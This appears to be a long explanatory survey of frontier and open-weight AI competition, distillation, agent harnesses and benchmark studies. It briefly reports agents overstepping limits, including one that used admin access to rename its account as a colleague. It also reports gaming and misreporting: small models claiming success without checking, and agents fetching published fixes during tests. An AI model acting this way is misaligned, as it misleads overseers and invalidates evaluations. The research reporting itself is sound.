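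Epoch argues that all this narrows a tenfold gap in compute but doesn't close it. The leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights. The leaders also pay more, with a junior researcher earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the leaders would keep improving their models during that time.

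### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its capability index, between January and late May 2026. An earlier analysis had put the average at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. In a separate comparison that ran to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The open-weight gap and China's lag are different measures, since some of the best open-weight models in those years came from Meta, an American company. People often treat them as the same because most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese.

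The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results. The open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

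The choice of test matters even more. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis's index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which were among K3's strengths, made up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

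Kimi K3 did even worse at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by British and American government institutes, which gave models known software flaws and measured how far they got in exploiting them. K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models got full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 on none.

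This explains much of the difference between Epoch's figure of four months and the six to 12 months given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Amodei gave that range in May for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a cyber lag of six to seven months in October, at the bottom of his range. It also lists a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see his Chinese rivals, but Epoch's cyber measurements don't contradict him.

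Followers also tend to do worse on tests they haven't seen. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only a few months old. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre may have a political agenda, and notes that Artificial Analysis found a steady gap while CAISI found a widening one. But Epoch also warns that its own four-month estimate may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones.

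Finally, the lags above measure how long ago the leaders had what the followers have now. A government worried about a particular capability wants to know when the followers will get what the leaders have now, which will take longer than the measured lag if the leaders are speeding up. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Jie Tang, Z.ai's founder, was a little more optimistic, predicting that China would have a model in the class of Claude Fable before the first quarter of 2027, according to Axios.

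A reasonable estimate of how far followers trailed the leaders in mid-2026 is four to six months in general ability and six months or more in cyber capabilities. Both estimates exclude anything the leaders hadn't released.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a follower train on a stronger model's answers, which is more direct than working from a published method. The follower's engineers send many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher. They discard the bad answers, using automatic checks or another model as a judge, and train their own model, the student, to predict the good ones token by token. A teacher's worked solution shows the student what to do at every step, whereas in reinforcement learning a weak model may fail a hard problem hundreds of times before it has a success to learn from. In the strict sense of distillation, the student also learns to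 match the probability that the teacher gave to each possible next token, but a rival using a paid service generally gets only the text.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice, in an investigation NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

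DeepSeek tested how much smaller models could learn from its R1 model through distillation. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen models trained on R1's output scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Models trained this way also tend to be weaker at recalling facts, whatever their size. Epoch calls this and similar evidence patchy, but guesses from it that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though not tenfold. A follower will probably still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

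On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations", resellers that get around the American companies' regional bans by hiding where requests come from. They said distillation was the core of the six companies' development, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

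Some details in the agencies' account don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after V3 and R1 first came out in December 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek did release later versions, but the stated period is still too early for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The agencies also said that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. That is long enough for the data to affect the last stages of training, but not to explain how Moonshot pretrained a model of that size.

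China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. Its spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the state newspaper's account, added that the agencies had given no evidence. The charge of a double standard has some basis. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms, and using fake accounts to get around a ban differs from studying a model that its developer gave away.

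The most specific figures come from Anthropic, which attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP, lists these counts. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified them, and they are minimums that cover different periods. They are good evidence that distillation was widespread, but they don't show how much the resulting models gained from it.

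An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* argued that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but far from all of it. The evidence fits this view better than Washington's. K3 is also a much bigger model than its predecessors, and its score on Epoch's index matched the earlier trend for Chinese models. Open-weight models didn't get closer to the frontier on that index between 2025 and early 2026, so distillation may have done more to keep them from falling further behind than to narrow the gap.

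### Shorter leads and lower prices

A leader earns the most from a new model while nobody else sells anything as good. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop. To recover that during a six-month lead, the model has to bring in $500 million a month above its running costs, or $750 million a month if the lead lasts only four months. Customers don't all leave as soon as a substitute appears, but a shorter lead still means the leader must charge more, sell more or release the next model sooner.

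Companies can't easily charge more for routine work. In July, Tunguz calculated that the median open-weight frontier model was about 15% cheaper to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, about 90% cheaper. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many everyday tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. That week, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. That ranking overstates their share of the whole market, because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

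Buyers still pay a premium for the best models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, even though they thought Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had produced it. Altman wrote earlier in the year that he kept thinking he wanted models to be cheaper and faster more than smarter, but that intelligence still seemed to matter most. K3 is not an especially cheap alternative. Mowshowitz found that it was slow and used a lot of tokens, and he didn't expect it to replace the small, cheap open models.

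A leading developer can also make its models harder to copy. Besides using guardrails like those on Fable 5, it can subtly alter its answers to customers it suspects of distillation, as the US agencies advised. Keeping its best model private protects it more thoroughly, but then the developer can't sell it to the public.

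## How an AI agent works and how it differs from a productivity tool

Agents bring in much of the revenue that the leading developers are defending, and agent tasks count heavily in the rankings. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action, until it judges that it has met the goal. A productivity tool may use the same model, but it helps with one step at a time while a person directs the work.

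### One repair, done twice

Suppose three automated tests fail for a website's login code. A test is a small program that runs some code and compares the result with the expected one.

A programmer using an AI assistant runs the tests herself, reads the error messages and pastes them into a chat window. The assistant suggests a change to the code. If she thinks the change makes sense, she accepts it and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, she pastes in the new error message. When all the tests pass, she saves the change, describes it in a note and sends it to a colleague for review. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists chores like these among the manual steps that an assistant leaves to the programmer.

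With an agent, she types a single instruction to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. This example comes from Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, its coding agent. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, combines her instruction with a list of available tools and the project's rules, and sends it all to the model. For a longer job, the model may write a plan first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) says that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a tool just for keeping the plan up to date.

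A language model produces only text, so it can't run the tests itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its input. Here the tool is a terminal and the input is the command that starts the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The output shows three failures, so the model writes tool calls to read auth.ts and the test file. On its third pass through the loop, it writes tool calls to edit auth.ts and run the tests again.

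In Anthropic's example all three tests now pass. If one still failed, the harness would add the error message to the conversation like any other result, and the model would revise its plan, perhaps by opening a file it hadn't read. It would then request another edit and run the tests again. Once all the tests pass, the model writes an ordinary message that the bug is fixed. The harness treats a response without a tool call as the end of the job and returns control to the programmer.

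The loop therefore ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the work is done. A developer can also cap the number of passes or the money an agent spends. With a cap of two passes, the agent in Anthropic's example would have stopped before it edited anything.

Passing its tests is good evidence that a repair worked, but the tests may miss the fault. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. It cites research showing that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a popular set of coding problems, were due to weak tests or to solutions that had leaked into the training data.

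### What the harness supplies

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model produces text, and the harness does everything else. The paper divides the harness into six parts, which cover what the model observes, what enters its context, how the loop advances, which actions are available, what the system stores, and what checks or restrains the run.

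A tool definition describes an action the model can request. It has a name, a short description and a list of inputs. Codex's terminal tool, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Users can connect other tools, such as a weather service or a company database, through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard.

The harness also manages the model's context, the text that the model receives on each pass. The model retains nothing between passes, so the harness must supply the conversation again every time. If each pass adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation reaches 100,000 tokens after 100 passes, but the model has received about five million tokens in total. Developers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier calculations, which works only if the beginning of the text stays exactly the same. Bolin describes a bug that prevented this reuse by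 making Codex list its tools in an inconsistent order.

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches the limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this can lose early instructions, and recommends putting lasting rules in a file that the harness sends with every request. Safety rules are particularly easy to lose. Chen and colleagues describe research on "governance decay", in which a summary keeps what seems necessary for the task but omits a prohibition that hasn't yet come up.

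Permissions determine which tool calls the harness carries out. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command. In automatic mode, now the usual starting mode, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, according to Anthropic. After a refusal, the model receives a message and typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. Such limits may not cover every tool. When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, applied only to Codex's own terminal tool, and tools that users connected needed their own safeguards.

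For large jobs, the model can start sub-agents. Each one works on part of the job with a separate context and returns only its final result, which keeps the main conversation short. The harness also logs every message, tool call and result so that a person can find out what happened or go back to an earlier point. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that it can undo the edit, but it can't undo changes to a remote database. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) compared 70 public agent projects and found that few had auditing strong enough for high-stakes use.

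### Where the difference lies

Access to tools doesn't distinguish agents from assistants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and adopts one that covers any AI system with tools that let it take actions. By that definition, a chat assistant that uses a tool to run one calculation would count as an agent.

One useful distinction between an assistant and an agent is who chooses the next step. An assistant stops after each suggestion so that a person can decide what to do with it. In an agent, the model chooses the next step and the agent carries on, so it can work longer without attention. It may also make changes before anyone has checked them, and the person often reviews the finished work instead of each step.

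Many products now do both. GitHub Copilot began in 2021 as an autocomplete tool for programmers, and GitHub now sorts its features into "assistive" and "agentic". In Ask mode, Copilot answers questions and suggests code. GitHub says that in Agent mode, Copilot decides which files to change, makes the edits and keeps going until the task is done. A third version, the cloud agent, works in the background on GitHub's servers. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the cloud agent has access to one repository, where a project's code is stored, and works on a separate branch, a parallel copy that doesn't affect the main version until someone merges it.

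| | Ask mode | Agent mode | Cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The programmer | The model | The model |
| How long it runs unattended | For one answer | Until the task is complete, though the programmer can watch and step in | In the background until the work is ready |
| What it can change | Nothing until the programmer uses a suggestion | Files in the project, and whatever approved commands affect | A separate branch of one repository |
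| When a person reviews | Before using each suggestion | During the work | After the work, before merging it |

Settings can make an agent work more like an assistant. If the harness asks for approval before every command, the programmer controls what happens, though the model still proposes each step. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the tool only makes suggestions. At the highest, a manager agent takes jobs from a queue, assigns them to other agents and brings in a person only when something goes wrong. Osmani, a software engineer, warns that people who have to approve every action soon tire of it, and the requests begin to look alike. They may then approve every step without really reviewing any.

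### What happens when people use agents

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026), presented at the information systems conference PACIS, compared Copilot's Ask and Agent modes in a controlled experiment with 24 developers. The developers worked on existing software that was unfamiliar to them. Mean completion time was 61.7% lower with Agent mode than with Ask mode, and the workload they reported on a standard questionnaire was 57.4% lower. Code correctness did not improve significantly.

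At that speed, a developer could finish about 2.6 tasks in the time one task took with the assistant. The result for correctness is harder to interpret, because an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction. Developers using the agent also shifted from working actively with the tool to passively supervising it. Appelt and Glauben worry that this could lead people to rely too much on agents and lose skills. People need those skills to notice when an agent has gone wrong.

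Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divide work with an AI agent when they choose their own tasks. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by around 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took around ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100.

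Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject. An instruction from someone a classifier rated a novice led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Novices had a success confirmed in the transcript, for instance by passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with intermediate or greater expertise. A programming career mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in each of the ten largest occupations had success rates within seven percentage points of software engineers' rate.

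Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a person who writes precise instructions and confirms the result could score well on both. The study also excluded sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. People therefore probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all use of Claude Code than in the sessions studied.

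Anthropic's autonomy study found that in interactive use, Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people were allowing agents less autonomy than the models could handle.

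People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in, which works only if they notice a problem before the agent does something they can't undo.

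Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Of these, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long job. Suppose a job has N steps, all of them have to be right, and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then

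chance of finishing the job = p^N

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for one that is 99.9% reliable. The chance of finishing falls below 50% after 69 steps for the first agent and after 693 for the second. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets an agent finish jobs about ten times as long with the same 50% chance of success. METR's time horizon uses the same 50% threshold, which helps explain how it can rise quickly while scores on short questions barely move.

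*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this formula only as a baseline, because steps aren't independent and agents can correct mistakes. One error often leads to others. In an early GPT-4 coding agent, 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% succeeded after a failed edit. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Earlier errors may not explain all of this decline, since hard tasks produce more errors throughout and the last steps of a job may be harder than the first.

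*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 attempts by ten models. On average, the models solved 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula predicts about 34%. Three of the models still solved at least 79% of the longest tasks. Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted, solving 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of those about four times as long, for which the formula predicts 33%. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts because errors persist, which fits Qwen3 30B's results but not the averages. Errors evidently build up in some models, while others avoid or repair them.

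Fixing mistakes along the way can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long job. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but tests catch nine out of ten mistakes and the agent fixes every one they catch. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing a 100-step job rises from 37% to about 90%, even though the model's first attempts are no better.

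Wang and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and roughly half of those contain an error. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing a contaminated run at each step, about 60% survive, nearly all of them clean. They chose these probabilities for illustration and didn't measure them, but the model shows how an agent that often makes mistakes can still finish long jobs if it finds and repairs them soon enough.

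Agents often miss chances to correct an error. Wang and colleagues had Claude examine 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from errors.

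One run that Wang and colleagues describe shows how a small error can spread. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

How well a check works depends on the evidence it uses. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents reported a fault in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. This helps explain why agents have done so well in programming, where a failed test usually produces an explicit error. Other mistakes are hard to repair even after an agent finds them. An agent that doesn't receive confirmation of a payment may try again and pay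 twice. In one benchmark, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

### Why developers who want AGI care about agents

The "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's charter and Legg's minimal AGI would both be agents. A model that answered every question very well but lost track of its task after 50 steps would not meet either definition, because most jobs involve long sequences of work in which people notice problems and change their plans.

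*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to better reliability and recovery from errors, more than to reasoning or tool use alone. A developer that improves these abilities can make a model useful for much longer jobs, including some in AI research, even if the model knows no more than before.

Developers can also train models for this work by applying reinforcement learning to whole tasks that require tools. Guo and colleagues describe how models are learning some of the planning, tool use and recovery that engineers first built into harnesses. The harness still has to provide access to tools, store results and enforce limits. Chen and colleagues found no controlled comparison that settles how much of an agent's ability to finish long tasks comes from the model rather than the harness. The answer matters a great deal to companies that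 build harnesses but don't train frontier models.

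## Whether agent frameworks can compete with the makers of models

Agent frameworks are reusable software that developers use to build agents and their harnesses. Most groups that make them don't train frontier models and rely on other companies' models. Better software can get noticeably more work out of the same model, and among the leading models, the software can matter more than the choice of model. But rivals can copy it, and models keep gaining the ability to do parts of its work. In a recent comparison of 12 models, no harness brought a weak model close to the leaders.

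### From AutoGPT to the laboratories' own kits

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) traces the usual design of an agent to ReAct, a research method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. AutoGPT made the idea famous in March 2023. Its creator, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, put GPT-4 in a loop where it wrote its own list of subtasks and worked through them, searching the web and saving notes to files. AutoGPT became very popular within weeks, but it often got stuck repeating the same steps and rarely finished anything difficult.

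LangChain, which Harrison Chase had started in late 2022, spread among developers in the same months. It supplied ready-made parts, such as connections to different companies' models, document search and memory, and programmers could join them in a fixed order. In 2024 the company behind LangChain released LangGraph, which represents an agent as a graph of steps with branches and loops. LangGraph can save the agent's state after each step, so a run can wait for a person's approval or resume after a crash.

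Two academic projects focused on programming. SWE-agent (2024) replaced commands designed for people with simpler ones designed for a model, and Guo and colleagues credit it with first showing that this could substantially raise a model's score without changing the model. OpenHands (2024) gave agents a sandbox in which to write code, run commands and browse the web, and let developers choose the model.

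OpenClaw brought agents to a wider public. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as an assistant that runs on a person's own computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and can use their email, calendar and files. Microsoft Agent Framework, introduced in October 2025, is aimed at businesses. It combines AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft project in which several agents converse, with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft project that connects models to company software.

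In 2025, the model makers also gave away their own kits for building agents. OpenAI released its Agents SDK in March, and Anthropic offered the harness that runs Claude Code as the Claude Agent SDK in September.

Guo and colleagues describe how engineers focused first on wording prompts, then on choosing context, then on the harness, and most recently on training models specifically for agent work. A framework maker can work on the first three with a rented model, but training requires an open-weight model or the cooperation of a laboratory.

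### Evidence that the harness matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects success more than the model does when the models are similarly capable. It cites measurements in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On a smaller version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in one harness and 34% in another. GPT-5 went from 46% to 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

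The framework maker LangChain raised an agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model. It rewrote the agent's instructions and added automatic checks.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 SWE-bench bugs. They chose three models with similar coding scores, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and tested each in three harnesses. The minimal one didn't compress the conversation, retry failed tool calls or check the agent's work. The second added compression and retries. The third also checked each step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

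Going from the minimal harness to the full one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the three models differed by at most five points within any harness. The models' ranking also changed with the harness. Zhang and colleagues counted six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of those depend on a half-point difference, or one attempt in 200.

### Evidence that the model matters more

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same benchmark. They examined 9,374 attempts by 19 agents built from eight frameworks and 14 models. Among agents built on SWE-agent, the one with the best model solved 51.5 percentage points more of the tasks than the one with the worst.

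The gap in scores between frameworks appeared to shrink as models improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, a gap of 19.4 points. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap between the two frameworks was 3.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5's scores in OpenHands and in a framework from the software company Sonar were within 0.9 points of each other.

This trend depends on which frameworks one compares. The last gap is between a different pair of frameworks. A third framework, from the consultancy EPAM, solved 76.8% of tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, ten percentage points more than SWE-agent. With EPAM's result included, the gap roughly halved from one model to the next instead of falling by four fifths. Frameworks also have less room to differ when models solve almost 80% of a benchmark.

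Mehtiyev and Assunção provide better evidence by comparing which tasks each agent solved. Two agents that both used Claude Opus 4.5 had the same result on 93% of tasks, whereas agents that used SWE-agent with different models agreed on 47% to 85%. By chance, two unrelated agents that each solve 79% of tasks should agree on about 67%, far below 93%.

The harness also made little difference to quality in investment banking. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that takes bankers five hours on average, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. Across three harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score varied by 0.3 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.2. Speed varied more, with GPT-5.2 taking about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and nearly 30 in OpenHands.

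*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison of models and harnesses. In November, the researchers ran 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records. The models' average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%, while the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, passed 21.3% of attempts in its best harness. OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain, had the highest average of the harnesses, but by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

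### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the models and harnesses that researchers choose to compare. Zhang and colleagues divide the variance of the scores into three parts:

total variance = variance between models + variance between harnesses + variance from particular pairings

The first part measures how much the models' averages differ, and the second how much the harnesses' averages differ. The third is the remainder, which arises because some models work unusually well or badly in some harnesses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model accounts for about 3% of the variance and the harness for 88%. Koc and colleagues tested 11 models in all five harnesses. Applying the same formula to their scores gives 96% for the model and less than 1% for the harness.

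Yet among Koc and colleagues' three best models, whose averages are within 1.1 points of one another, the model accounts for just 2%, the harness for 55% and the pairing for 43%. The two studies are therefore compatible. Customers deciding between a leading model and a much weaker one should consider the model first, but those deciding among the leaders may gain more by finding the right harness. The design of the harnesses also matters, since Zhang and colleagues included a deliberately bare one and Koc and colleagues used five finished products.

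Better models may benefit less from a good harness on some kinds of work and more on others. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared ten models and found that stronger ones gained less from the harness when repairing reported bugs but more on open-ended work in a code repository. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the prediction that better models would be less sensitive to the harness, using questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most, and scores for one Claude Opus model varied by 28 points. The trend that Mehtiyev and Assunção found may therefore be partly specific to bug-fixing, where current models already do well.

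Very small models need the most help from a framework. Wang and Huang built Mingbird for models that run on a laptop. These models often stop without producing the requested file, repeat one action until time runs out, or report success without checking. Mingbird inspects the working folder and prevents the agent from finishing if a check fails. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the other harnesses. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tests, so the gap may be smaller in other tests. But their explanation, that large models do much of this checking themselves, fits the finding that frameworks matter less for strong models on familiar tasks.

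Some apparent harness effects may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of bugs, Claude Code averaged only 0.2 points more than mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a terminal.

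A few differences in Liu and Han's results were too large to dismiss. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight or nine points with one Qwen model, whose answers sometimes hit a length limit that OpenCode didn't work around. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Neither result is much evidence of how well OpenCode performs in general.

Budgets and test conditions can matter as much as harness design. In another study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Internet access can distort a coding test even more. When Liu and Han allowed it in early runs, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts.

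Harnesses also differ in how much computation they use for the same result. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness. With the model held fixed, token use nearly doubled over those releases, but performance did not improve significantly.

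According to these studies, framework makers can advance general capability, but only to a limited extent. They can fix a poor match between a model and its tools, and they can help with long, open-ended work that a model handles poorly by itself. However, a simple harness already performs about as well as an elaborate one on many coding tasks, and many of the best harnesses are open source, so one group's improvement soon becomes available to everyone.

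### The advantage of owning both

A company that makes both the model and the harness can train one for the other. During reinforcement learning, the model can practise with the same tools, instructions and error messages it will encounter in the finished product. But such training can make a model dependent on its harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

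*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest case of this advantage. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the researchers' own harness and 71.3 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a gain of 20.5 points, or about 40%, that moved it from well behind GPT-5.2 to well ahead. But this comparison covered only ten scenarios, and GPT-5.2 gained just 1.3 points in OpenAI's SDK. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also did best in Anthropic's SDK. That SDK may suit many models, or the Chinese developers may have trained theirs to use it.

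Results from later tests are more mixed. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 multilingual office tasks. The table shows its results alongside those from AgencyBench and ShellBench, with all scores out of 100.

| Model | Benchmark | Score in its maker's harness | Best score in another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AgencyBench | 71.3 | 50.8 |
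| GPT-5.2 | AgencyBench | 58.7 | 57.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | PolyWorkBench | 92.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | PolyWorkBench | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | ShellBench | 63.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ShellBench | 64.7 | 65.3 |

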